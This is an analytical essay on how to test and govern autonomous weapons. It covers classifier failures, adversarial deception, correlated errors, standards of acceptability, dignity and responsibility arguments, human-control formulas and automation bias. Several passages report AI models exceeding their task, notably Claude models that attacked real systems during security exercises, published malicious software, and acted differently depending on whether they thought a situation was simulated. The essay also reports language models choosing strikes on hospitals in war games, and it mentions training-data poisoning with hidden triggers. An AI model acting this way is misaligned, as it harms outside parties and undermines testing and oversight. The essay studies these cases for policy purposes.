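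The radar work is less encouraging. In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on radar pictures of 30 vehicle types at a steep viewing angle but left out that angle for the other ten. The network then identified only 9% of steep-angle pictures of those ten correctly, and misidentified 90% as one of the 30 types it had been trained on at that angle. With no steep-angle pictures of any type, it had scored 22%, so adding data for most vehicles made it worse at recognising the rest. The network had to choose one of the 40 types, and an option to decline might have helped. But it did well on the 30 types, and a user who checked only those would have thought it competent at that angle.

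Shaya suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on the network's own confidence. The operator knows the viewing angle, so the system can pass a picture to an analyst whenever the nearest training pictures come from a very different angle. This works for angles, which are easy to record, but it is harder to tell whether a picture is unlike anything in the training data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested a method for flagging unfamiliar radar pictures and found it a poor guide to where the classifier would fail. The method flagged most of the pictures in a collection that the classifier handled well, and fewer in another collection where the classifier did worse.

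For a drone that has lost its link, declining means not attacking, so a test would have to count both the extra targets it misses and the mistakes it avoids.

### An enemy who chooses the test

Conditions can change by chance, but in a war an enemy will also try to change them to make the system fail. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made image-recognition software read it as a speed limit sign. An enemy who found a pattern that made the software mistake tanks for lorries would paint it on every tank. The failure rate would then jump from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 1. The 30,000 failure-free trials would not have revealed this weakness, because none of them included the pattern.

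Such tricks mostly cause missed targets. An enemy could also try to provoke attacks on civilians, for instance by tampering with training data so that the classifier treats a certain civilian vehicle as military. Ordinary testing should catch a classifier that always makes this mistake, but probably not one that makes it only when a particular mark appears on the vehicle's roof.

Enemies also adapt without knowing anything about the software. As The Strategist notes, an AI may learn in peacetime to look for a habit that the enemy drops after a few weeks of combat.

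A test result is not a reliable forecast of how a system will perform against an enemy who tries to deceive it. Trials measure average performance over the situations the testers thought of, but a clever opponent looks for the worst situation and repeats it. Testers can imitate this by employing people to attack the system, but the result then depends on how inventive those people were, which the rule of three cannot express as a level of confidence. Human soldiers also fall for decoys and camouflage, so the risk of deception is not in itself an argument against machines.

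### Mistakes that copies share

The average rate also does not show how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 1,000 drones each meet one civilian vehicle, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking it. The average is 0.1 wrong attacks per operation. If the drones fail independently, about nine in ten operations have no wrong attack, and nearly all the others have one. Suppose instead that all the drones carry the same classifier, and that an unusual fog, which covers the area on 1 day in 10,000, makes it classify every vehicle as a tank. The average is still 0.1, but the force goes years without a wrong attack and then attacks 1,000 civilian vehicles in a day.

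These two forces would count as equally safe under a limit set only as an average rate. Most people would want a separate limit for the worst plausible day.

Shared mistakes also weaken redundancy, the usual engineering remedy for unreliable parts. If three classifiers each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote on a target is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If they are three copies of one program processing the same image, the majority vote is wrong 1% of the time.

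In September 2026, Anthropic described a real case of repeated error. In a security exercise, its model Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to break into the computers of a fictional company. The exercise was accidentally connected to the internet, where a real company had a similar name, and four separate runs attacked that company. This doesn't establish how often copies of a model fail together. The four runs shared instructions as well as training, but so would drones of the same type sent on the same mission.

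People also share mistakes. Every officer who relied on the target database for Minab had the same wrong entry. But people usually differ in training, eyesight and temperament, so one of them may object.

### Weapons that keep learning

If a weapon updates itself during use, its clean trials were run on a version that no longer exists, so strictly speaking *n* goes back to zero. The update may have improved the weapon, but nobody has measured whether it did. Homeland Security News Wire adds that the enemy can influence what such a weapon learns, through camouflage, deception and electronic warfare. After a month of decoys, a weapon might learn to classify real launchers as harmless. It might also start to classify civilian vehicles as military ones.

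The simple solution is to stop the weapon from learning in the field and to test each new version before release. But a classifier that has stopped learning gets steadily worse as the enemy changes its vehicles and habits, and a full set of trials takes time. A force at war may have to choose between an old version that tested well and an untested new one that probably works better.

One compromise is to retest only the behaviour that matters most, such as sparing civilian vehicles, after each update. This is reasonable if the update is small, but it is hard to predict which behaviour a change to a neural network will affect.

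### What recent tests of frontier models measured

The clearest evidence about consistency comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published in November. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question.

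Models can show a drop of that size without being erratic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The chance of at least one mistake also grows with the number of decisions a weapon makes. At 97%, a system would get through 50 decisions without a mistake about 22% of the time.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 picture questions, also found consistent weaknesses in tasks that people do easily. These results matter for any proposal to let a language model choose targets from a video feed.

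Neither exam measures how often a model would misidentify a target. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so their exam concentrates on weak spots and probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that models made significant progress on the exam within six months. And a drone would more likely use a small vision model trained for one job, which may make quite different errors. Still, the exams give Amodei's premise some support, because even the best models of late 2026, which are stronger than those he was writing about, make elementary mistakes about what is in a picture.

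Anthropic's September assessment concerns judgement more than perception. It covers four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions wrongly said there was no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation.

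Anthropic tested whether the model could have identified its target as real. It showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written this at only about 1% of its steps. When the company reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the target was real, the model more often noted the possibility but was about as likely to continue. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

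The gap between 79% and 1% is worrying for weapons because a model could recognise signs of civilians well when examiners show it one picture at a time, as they do with tank classifiers, yet explain those signs away halfway through an attack. Reminders to stay within the limits of the task also became less effective over time. When Anthropic inserted one, the model stopped 90% of the time if it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since.

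The incidents also show how much a failure rate depends on the conditions under which it is measured. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four, which involved seven runs in all. When the company recreated the situation, however, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Presumably very few of the transcripts had given a model the same opportunity. Anthropic's tests before release had not included an exercise with such mixed signals, and they did not reveal behaviour this serious.

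The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time in the recreated exercise. Each time, they first stated, correctly, that they were in a simulation. If a model acts differently when it believes the situation is real, even many trials on a practice range may not predict what it does in a war.

These were computer attacks by models that had been told to break into something and were running without the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack. That reasoning doesn't apply to an autonomous weapon, because someone has told it to attack. However, a weapon's designers could restrict what it can hit, while these models could reach the whole internet.

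### Language models in simulated wars

For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war with three language models that are now well behind the frontier. In each simulation, one model played six countries for 14 turns, and each country could choose three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on airbases and bridges, but also on a hospital and a refugee camp. At least one country attacked a civilian target in 16.7% of the simulations with Google's Gemini 2.5, about a third of those with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 66.7% of those with Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

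The failure rate depends on whether it is counted per simulation or per action. LLaMA broke the rule in two thirds of its simulations, but it chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation out of as many as 252 actions, which is a little over 1% of its choices. It would therefore fail a limit of "less than 5%" by the first count and pass by the second.

Drinkall measured an error that target-recognition tests leave out. The model chose to strike a hospital even though the menu identified it as one. A weapon that recognised every target correctly could still do this if a language model set its objectives. But the simulations had no commander or lawyer to overrule the models, and real military software might not offer the option of striking a hospital. The results are evidence against letting those particular models choose targets without restrictions, and they provide no estimate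 for a newer model under strict rules.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had more recent models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models often bluffed, and none chose to give way, though some reduced the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. The most useful finding for anyone designing a test is that deadlines affected which models won. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a time limit but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a limit and won six of eight with one.

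Those numbers are small, and winning a game isn't the same as avoiding mistakes. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have given a poor idea of how it behaved under a deadline. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which reviews earlier war games, reports that models also differ widely, with a small version of LLaMA 3.1 escalating far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A result for one model in one scenario is therefore weak evidence about other models or scenarios.

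Payne and Drinkall tested models as heads of government, a role that nobody in the dispute over Claude proposed to give them. None of these studies tests Amodei's premise directly, which would require giving a frontier model a sensor feed, rules of engagement and a realistic mixture of soldiers and civilians, then counting its wrong attacks per encounter. Even a good result would not settle how low the count should be, which depends partly on how often soldiers make the same mistakes.

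## Which standard the machine must meet, and the view that none is enough

Tests can show how often a weapon attacks the wrong people, but they can't settle what error rate is acceptable. One approach is to compare the machine with whatever would otherwise do the job. Another is to set a minimum standard that applies regardless of how well people perform. Some opponents of autonomous weapons reject both approaches because they think no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

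### Four standards

Michael Horowitz told Schneider that an autonomous weapon is ready when it is "as good as or better than existing weapon systems". He trusts armed forces to apply this standard because commanders and operators may die if their weapons don't work. That gives them a stronger incentive to prevent errors that could kill their own crew, such as a checkpoint gun missing a car bomb, than errors that kill strangers, such as the gun firing on a family. Horowitz also assumes that a person remains responsible for every use of force and that the Pentagon obeys the law.

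In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin compares the machine with the soldier who would otherwise decide. He expects robots to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no anger or fear. It also need not interpret new information to fit existing expectations, as the crew of the USS Vincennes may have done before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

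Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had needlessly hit or kicked a civilian or damaged Iraqi property, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Honest mistakes are also common. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. These findings make the human standard look beatable, but they aren't evidence that a machine can beat it. Arkin himself says that developing software that can tell fighters from civilians better than people can is one of the "daunting problems remaining".

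A more demanding standard is the performance of a person and a machine working together. Horowitz (2016) made a similar comparison in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, predicting that armed forces would be very unlikely to adopt autonomous munitions unless they were demonstrably better than semi-autonomous ones. Such a team can still fail. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defence system mistook a US Navy jet for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. CNA reports that the operator let the system engage without checking information that identified the aircraft as friendly.

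A fixed minimum does not take into account how well people perform. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, reports that the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues for perfection, because we can expect human soldiers not to target civilians. Lewis objects that soldiers often kill civilians by mistake. That shows the standard is hard to meet, but people can still have a duty that they often fail to fulfil. Lewis prefers the view of the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare weapons to bridges, which engineers build to withstand a stated load and no more. They argue that the machine must pose no greater risk to civilians than a human soldier would, even if it protects the army's own troops. In practice, this is close to Arkin's standard.

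### A car that does not slow down

A car speeds towards a military checkpoint, and the driver ignores the soldiers' hand signals. Stars and Stripes' *U.S. seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006) reports that the American procedure in Iraq ended with warning shots, then shots to disable the vehicle or kill the driver. US troops may fire in self-defence if they see "hostile intent", which means "the threat of imminent use of force", according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016).

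Soldiers can fail to recognise an attacker or mistake civilians for attackers. FindLaw reports that an Iraqi officer blew up his car at a checkpoint on March 29, 2003, killing four American soldiers. Two days later, troops from the same division fired on a vehicle that kept coming after a warning shot, and killed civilians.

Over the following years, mistaken shootings were far more common than justified ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011) counted 681 reported civilian deaths in incidents like these in Iraq, more than five times the number of insurgents killed. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded international forces in Afghanistan, said of such shootings there that "none has proven to have been a real threat". *Dangerous feelings* (Gregory, 2019) reviewed 154 declassified incident reports from the two wars. In one,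 soldiers shot a man holding a round object that turned out to be a potato.

These figures leave out the cars that soldiers correctly let through, so none of them is an error rate. The following example therefore uses invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 civilian cars and 10 car bombs approach a checkpoint without slowing down.

| Who decides to fire | Civilian cars fired on (of 10,000) | Car bombs stopped (of 10) |
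|---|---|---|
| Soldiers at the roadside | 50 | 8 |
| Machine alone | 10 | 7 |
| Soldier at a remote gun, advised by the machine | 4 | 8 |

The machine passes Arkin's test because it fires on 10 civilian cars instead of 50. Arkin hopes that robots will spare civilians, "ideally" without losing military effectiveness, so the extra bomb the machine misses need not disqualify it. Under Horowitz's standard the result is unclear, because the machine is better than the existing arrangement at sparing civilians but worse at stopping bombs, and somebody has to decide whether sparing 40 more cars justifies missing one more bomb.

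The machine alone does worse than the soldier and machine together. It also fails a fixed limit of one civilian car in 10,000, but so do both alternatives. Unlike a comparison, a fixed limit can therefore lead to the conclusion that nobody should fire at cars on that road. The army might have to block the road with concrete instead.

Existing law doesn't set a number for such a minimum. Investigators of a checkpoint shooting ask whether the soldiers had grounds to believe the driver was a threat. A machine has no beliefs to examine, so somebody would have to turn that test into a permitted error rate.

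The example also shows a weakness in Arkin's comparison. Much of the robot's advantage comes from having no frightened people next to the road, so it can let the car get closer before firing. But a soldier operating a gun by cable from behind a wall has most of the same advantage. Comparing the robot with soldiers at the roadside therefore credits autonomy with a benefit that comes from distance. This is a good reason to compare the robot with a person and machine together instead, at least where the link between them is secure.

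Comparative standards also change with human performance. CNA reports that US forces in Iraq introduced new guidance and tactics for these incidents in mid-2005, and that civilian casualties then continued at a lower level. If better signs and a better road layout cut the soldiers' mistakes from 50 to 8, the same machine would fail Arkin's test. An army that trained its soldiers badly would find it easier to justify replacing them with machines.

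### The user as part of the weapon

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood thinks it is a mistake to assess the machine by itself. Even a rifle has no single level of reliability, he argues, because it jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. If a missile like the HARM hits a civilian transmitter, he blames whoever fired it there, because the missile did what its designers said it would.

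Wood thinks we should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones. A commander who knows that a checkpoint gun misidentifies lorries at dusk can close the road at dusk. Wood suggests that an army might send autonomous drones to clear an enemy trench, with strict limits on place and time, because shelling it wouldn't involve any further judgement about targets either. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, also focuses on when, where and how to use such weapons.

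Wood is right that one figure for a machine's reliability is not enough. The capability band allows for this because its setting includes the users. But careful users can work around only the failures they foresee. Wood accepts that a weapon must be predictable to be reliable, and this condition is hard to meet for weapons that depend on neural networks. Engineers know that sand jams rifles, but nobody can list everything that might make a network mistake a family car for a threat. Shaya's radar network did very well in familiar places but failed in new ones.

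Wood replies that soldiers and assault dogs are also opaque and can still be highly reliable. But a handler gets to know one dog over years, whereas a machine's software can be replaced overnight. It is fair to blame users for ignoring a limitation in the manual, but much less fair to blame them for one the manufacturer never found. The crew of a checkpoint also cannot choose who drives towards it. The machine's own error rate in those conditions therefore remains essential evidence, even though the commander's choices affect it.

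### Dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who campaigns against these weapons, holds that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes" (quoted by Horowitz). The argument from dignity holds that killing a person wrongs them unless somebody has judged the killing permissible. A machine can compare a person with a target profile, but it cannot make a moral judgement. A machine that selects a person to kill therefore wrongs that person, even if it has correctly identified an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully have shot.

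The Red Cross also fears the loss of human judgement in the use of force. But the treaty rules it proposes would forbid autonomous attacks on people and only restrict those on objects, so an upper threshold would still apply to a gun that shoots down missiles.

Horowitz answers that the argument may romanticise war. People have killed one another impersonally on an industrial scale since at least the nineteenth century, and he cites the nearly 60,000 British casualties on the first day of the Somme and the firebombing of Tokyo. If each victim is entitled to an individual judgement, much of ordinary artillery and bombing is also wrong. Some opponents may accept that, but then their objection isn't specific to autonomous weapons. Even a soldier at a checkpoint, with a few seconds to decide whether to fire on a speeding car, can hardly judge the driver as an individual.

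Sparrow wants these weapons prohibited, but he concedes in *Robots and respect* that the argument works in its full strength only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just the means by which its commanders kill, whether its use shows disrespect is essentially a matter of convention. He thinks that is still enough to justify a ban. Conventions of respect can matter in war. Armies forbid mutilating a dead enemy, for example, even though it causes no pain. But conventions can change, so this version of the argument cannot show that no machine will ever be acceptable.

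### Responsibility

Sparrow is also known for the responsibility gap argument. Horowitz gives the example of a robot that clears a building and kills the civilians inside. The programmer may never have imagined the situation, and the commander may have had no reasonable way to predict the robot's actions. Punishing the robot would be pointless. If a just war requires that somebody can answer for each killing, nobody should have sent the robot in. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, adds that even a justified killing leaves a moral burden, which must stay with the people who decide to use force.

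Lewis denies that today's systems create a responsibility gap. Investigators would treat a robot like a faulty cruise missile, and the person who decided to use it would be responsible if the fault "could have been anticipated". But Sparrow is worried about faults that nobody could have anticipated.

Horowitz suggests holding the commander responsible for war crimes the robot commits, much as commanders today are generally held responsible for those their units commit. This could be unfair to a careful commander, but it would give commanders a strong reason to use the robot only where they were confident of what it would do.

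Having a person fire the weapon doesn't guarantee accountability either. Horowitz points out that nobody was personally held accountable when a Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003. In the reports that Gregory reviewed, investigators concluded that soldiers had followed the rules of engagement in 119 of 154 incidents and had broken them in only five. Still, investigators can ask a soldier what he saw and why he fired.

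If legislators can close the gap by deciding in advance who is responsible for the robot's actions, the argument is about institutions, like Amodei's point about oversight. It would justify keeping these weapons out of use only until those rules exist.

### Surrender and mercy

Critics also say that machines cannot recognise surrender or show mercy, which are different abilities. The law forbids attacks on people who are surrendering, whereas mercy can mean sparing an enemy whom the law permits a soldier to kill. Horowitz contrasts a soldier who holds fire because an enemy looks about to surrender with a robot that would follow its orders.

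Testers can measure how well a machine recognises surrender. Machines may perform badly at this, but future ones could do better. Engineers could also program a weapon to spare some lawful targets, such as anyone not holding a gun. Critics who value mercy might reply that following such a rule is not mercy, because nobody has looked at the person and chosen to let him live.

Arkin's answer is that the emotions behind mercy also produce panic and revenge. His evidence can support the other side too, though. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement. Arkin presents this as a human failing, but some of those soldiers may simply have been reluctant to kill. (Historians have long disputed the figure.)

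Human perception also has a mixed record. At a UN meeting in 2017, an observer worried that an autonomous weapon would not detect that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. CNA replies that soldiers in Afghanistan several times killed people who seemed to pose a threat, then discovered that they were mentally ill or impaired. But CNA also describes an attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010 in which helicopter crews fired on a convoy they took for enemy forces, causing 23 civilian casualties. The crews stopped because the people running away wore the bright colours typical of Afghan women's clothing. A weapon programmed only to destroy the vehicles would not have detected the mistake.

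### The cost of refusing a safer weapon

The bluntest reply to all these objections is that refusing a safer weapon means more people die. CNA argues that if autonomous weapons reduced the risk to civilians, the rule of precautions might even oblige states to use them. In the invented checkpoint example, replacing the roadside soldiers with the machine would spare 40 civilian cars.

However, the same legal rule would favour the soldier and machine together, since they would spare 46 cars. The argument is therefore strongest where the two cannot work together, as when a missile is seconds from a ship. The argument also rests on deaths per encounter, not total deaths. Horowitz reports the fear that autonomous weapons will make war seem easy to political leaders. If so, a weapon that makes fewer mistakes might still kill more people because its owners use it more.

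If a machine would save more civilians than any arrangement involving a person, opponents who appeal to dignity have to say whether they would accept the extra deaths that result from not using it. Some would, just as many people reject torture even when it might save lives. Arkin would not accept them. He favours a moratorium while researchers find out whether the humanitarian benefits are achievable, and he would accept a ban if the machines could not reduce civilian deaths. He has said, in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, that such robots are not a short-term goal for use in current conflicts.

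### What better AI cannot settle

Better AI could answer the objection about surrender, and new rules could answer much of the objection about responsibility. But some people believe that killing by machine always violates human dignity. For them, the capability band for attacks on people has no upper end, and a flawless test result would answer Amodei's worry about reliability but not Asaro's objection.

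Public opinion matters more to Sparrow's version, because that version depends on convention. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. The lowest-rated use everywhere was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

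People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept that system. But respondents' general view of AI's benefits predicted their answers about four times as strongly as this objection did. The survey is good evidence of unease about lethal autonomy and weaker evidence of a settled convention against it. Support would probably have been lower for a system that attacks, and respondents were not asked whether they would accept a machine that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

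## Defining the limit by human control

Many governments agree that people must keep control of weapons, even though they cannot agree on an error rate or on whether killing by machine violates human dignity. Even Russia, which sees no need for new restrictions, called human control important for obeying the law of armed conflict, according to the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A limit based on human control depends on what people know, decide and can stop when they use a weapon, and only indirectly on how well the machine performs. Governments disagree about what counts as control.

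### Three formulas

The formulas combine two ideas, judgement and control. The British government distinguished them at a UN consultation in May 2025 (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). Judgement is the ability to decide where, when and how to use a weapon, while control is the means to intervene and limit its effects. A weapon can allow one with very little of the other. A pilot who fires a HARM uses judgement before launch but can do nothing afterwards. A hurried officer with a stop button has some control but may not know whether to press it.

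US Directive 3000.09, as The Cove explains, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and designers must build weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply that judgement. The US government has said that this requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. Most of that involvement can come before the attack.

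Campaigners and many scholars prefer "meaningful human control", which 42 states endorsed in a joint statement in September 2025. The term has no agreed definition, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that existing definitions share: users have training and clear information; they can intervene, with enough time to understand what is happening first; the weapon is predictable and reliable; and somebody is accountable for it throughout its life. Stop Killer Robots (2026) particularly emphasises users' practical understanding of the system.

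Supporters of this formula disagree about when people must exercise control. Human Rights Watch told the UN consultation that people should exercise it at the time of the attack, because no one can weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military advantage before then. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reports that Heather Roff and Richard Moyes require deliberate human judgement over each engagement, while Merel Ekelhof argues that control is spread across the whole targeting process.

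The third formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", comes from UN drafts. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, adds specific measures for states to take. The ICRC (2026) valued such measures in a later draft as practical guidance. One of them is that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can neutralise itself. A drone that nobody can reach might therefore comply if it disarms itself after an hour.

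| Formula | Before an attack | During it | Afterwards | Phalanx on automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | People decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon | No fixed role for a person | People who authorised or operated the weapon answer for it | Passes |
| Meaningful human control | Trained users understand a tested, predictable weapon | Someone can intervene in time; on strict versions, someone judges each engagement | Someone is accountable | Passes only on loose versions |
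| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (December 2025 draft) | States test the weapon, train its users and limit its operation | The weapon cannot significantly change its mission without a person; it can be shut down or neutralises itself | States investigate possible violations | Passes at sea |

At the 2025 consultation, the United States objected that states interpret the UN phrase differently and that combining judgement with control gives them even more room to do so. The criticism is fair, but "appropriate levels" is just as open to interpretation.

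The text that the UN group adopted in September 2026 requires "control and human judgment", in the words of its chair. Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended putting "human" before both nouns. As the text is worded, a government might claim that software that keeps a drone inside a boundary provides the required control. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text no longer mentions predictability or reliability, which most definitions of meaningful human control include.

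### Testing the formulas on the Phalanx

In manual mode, the Phalanx ship-defence gun satisfies almost any version of these formulas, because a sailor fires it. Automatic mode separates them.

The American formula allows automatic mode because the captain has judged that missiles may be coming and that anything flying low and fast towards the ship is probably one of them.

Meaningful human control is harder to apply. The crew understands the gun and can override it, but has less than a minute to do so. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to use it. A sailor could press the override in that time, but could hardly find out whether there was a reason to. If a person must deliberate over each engagement, automatic mode doesn't meet the standard, and navies would have to give up a defence they have relied on since the 1980s. If the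 captain's choice of when and where to switch it on is enough, the gun meets the standard, but the standard then requires little more of the crew during an attack than the American formula does.

Under the UN formula, whether the ship's automatic gun is acceptable depends on where the ship is. Ireland suggested that the open sea might need less direct control than a city because few civilians are there. The same gun could fail the test in a harbour beside a busy airport. Human Rights Watch objected to this reasoning, partly because weapons tend to spread to places their designers never intended. Still, the emptiness of the sea is the main reason for allowing an automatic gun there, and a definition that ignored the surroundings would leave that reason out.

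If the formula requires a person to judge every engagement, the capability band has no upper threshold *U*. Looser formulas allow a *U*, but it depends on the users. A crew that knows its gun's weaknesses and uses it only in open water can safely accept a less discriminating gun than a crew in a harbour can.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires a person to fire the weapon.

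The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons relevant to the attack and to the facts that make those reasons apply. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a tank because its crew is firing on his troops. If the crew climbs out with raised hands, that reason no longer applies. A drone that recognises only the shape of a tank will attack anyway, so it fails to track the commander's reasons. The condition applies to the people and the machine together, so it is met if an operator sees the surrender and calls off the drone.

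The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system and who understood both what it could do and their own responsibility for it. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers know that the drone mistakes snow-covered lorries for tanks, but don't know that the commander is about to send it into a snowstorm. If the commander doesn't know about the flaw, tracing fails because no one person has all the relevant knowledge.

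The Phalanx does well on tracing because a trained captain decides to switch it on. It tracks the captain's reasons as long as the fast, low objects it detects are missiles. If a friendly pilot makes a low, fast approach, the captain's reason for firing no longer applies, but the gun may still fire.

This account explains why an approval button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A reviewer who approves everything doesn't make the system more responsive to reasons, while a weapon confined to an empty stretch of sea may need no reviewer. But the account gives no way to decide how much tracking is enough. No missile responds to every consideration that would move a conscientious soldier, and most soldiers under fire don't either.

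### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong model for machines that can act on their own. Direct oversight takes time, and it may be impossible if an enemy jams the communications link. They instead propose "meaningful human command", a term that Devitt introduced in 2023. Devitt's version relies on instructions written in advance for a range of situations, like the directives patients leave about their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base theirs on mission command, a military practice in which commanders set the purpose and limits of a task and let subordinates work out how to do it.

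In their worked example, a commander sends a driverless ambulance to take a wounded soldier to hospital and tells it to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The ambulance's message fails to get through, but the ambulance takes the detour anyway because its main purpose is to save the soldier. The commander later learns of the detour and approves.

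A weapon with the same freedom would be much more worrying, because a commander can approve a detour afterwards but can't undo a strike. A drone might be hunting rocket launchers in a valley, with its link down, when they move into a village two kilometres beyond the boundary the commander set. If the drone works like the ambulance, it follows them. This would also conflict with the December 2025 UN draft, under which a weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement.

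Mission command works among people partly because a lieutenant can understand the purpose of an order and faces punishment for abusing the freedom it gives. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't carry over to machines and that shared understanding and disciplined initiative carry over only in some contexts. They would rely on testing, built-in constraints and joint training instead.

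They also exaggerate the contrast between command and control. The Red Cross asks for control over a weapon's effects, not constant physical control, and Germany expects people to exercise most of their control before the weapon selects a target. Both positions already allow a commander to set limits and let the weapon work within them. Command adds permission to depart from those limits when the situation changes, which is the hardest part to justify for a weapon.

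### When approval makes an attack safer

In the earlier example, 5% of target recommendations were wrong. Careful reviewers caught 80% of these mistakes, so 1% of all recommendations led to wrong attacks. Hurried reviewers caught 20%, so 4% of all recommendations did.

Hurried approval prevents a fifth of the mistakes. But to bring wrong attacks back down to 1% of proposals with hurried reviewers, engineers would have to cut the software's error rate from 5% to 1.25%. If they cut it to 1%, the force could do equally well without reviewers. A force that relies on hurried approval therefore needs software that is almost accurate enough to attack without review.

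Better software can lead to more wrong attacks. Suppose an update reduces the share of proposed attacks that are wrong from 5% to 2%. Reviewers now see fewer mistakes, begin to trust the software and catch only 20% of the errors instead of 80%. The share of proposals that become wrong attacks then rises from 1% to 1.6%. The update reduces wrong attacks only if reviewers still catch more than half the errors.

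The reviewers in this example suffer from automation bias. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most prone to it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Participants' choices also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

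If soldiers follow the same pattern, a brief introduction to an AI system could leave them more prone to automation bias than no training. But the participants were members of the public who faced no danger, so the experiment can't show how often a trained crew would accept a bad recommendation. Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites research showing that the less time people have, the less they check recommendations, which is a problem for any weapon whose main advantage is speed.

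### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and then a US Navy jet. Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its account of both incidents on a study by John Hawley. In the Tornado incident, the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The group argues that this was too little time for the difference between automatic and manual mode to matter.

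The Army then tried to restore human control by having crews keep their launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone deliberately brought a launcher to ready status. In the second case, a tactical director gave the order to do this only as preparation, but the order automatically triggered an engagement. Hawley concluded that the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

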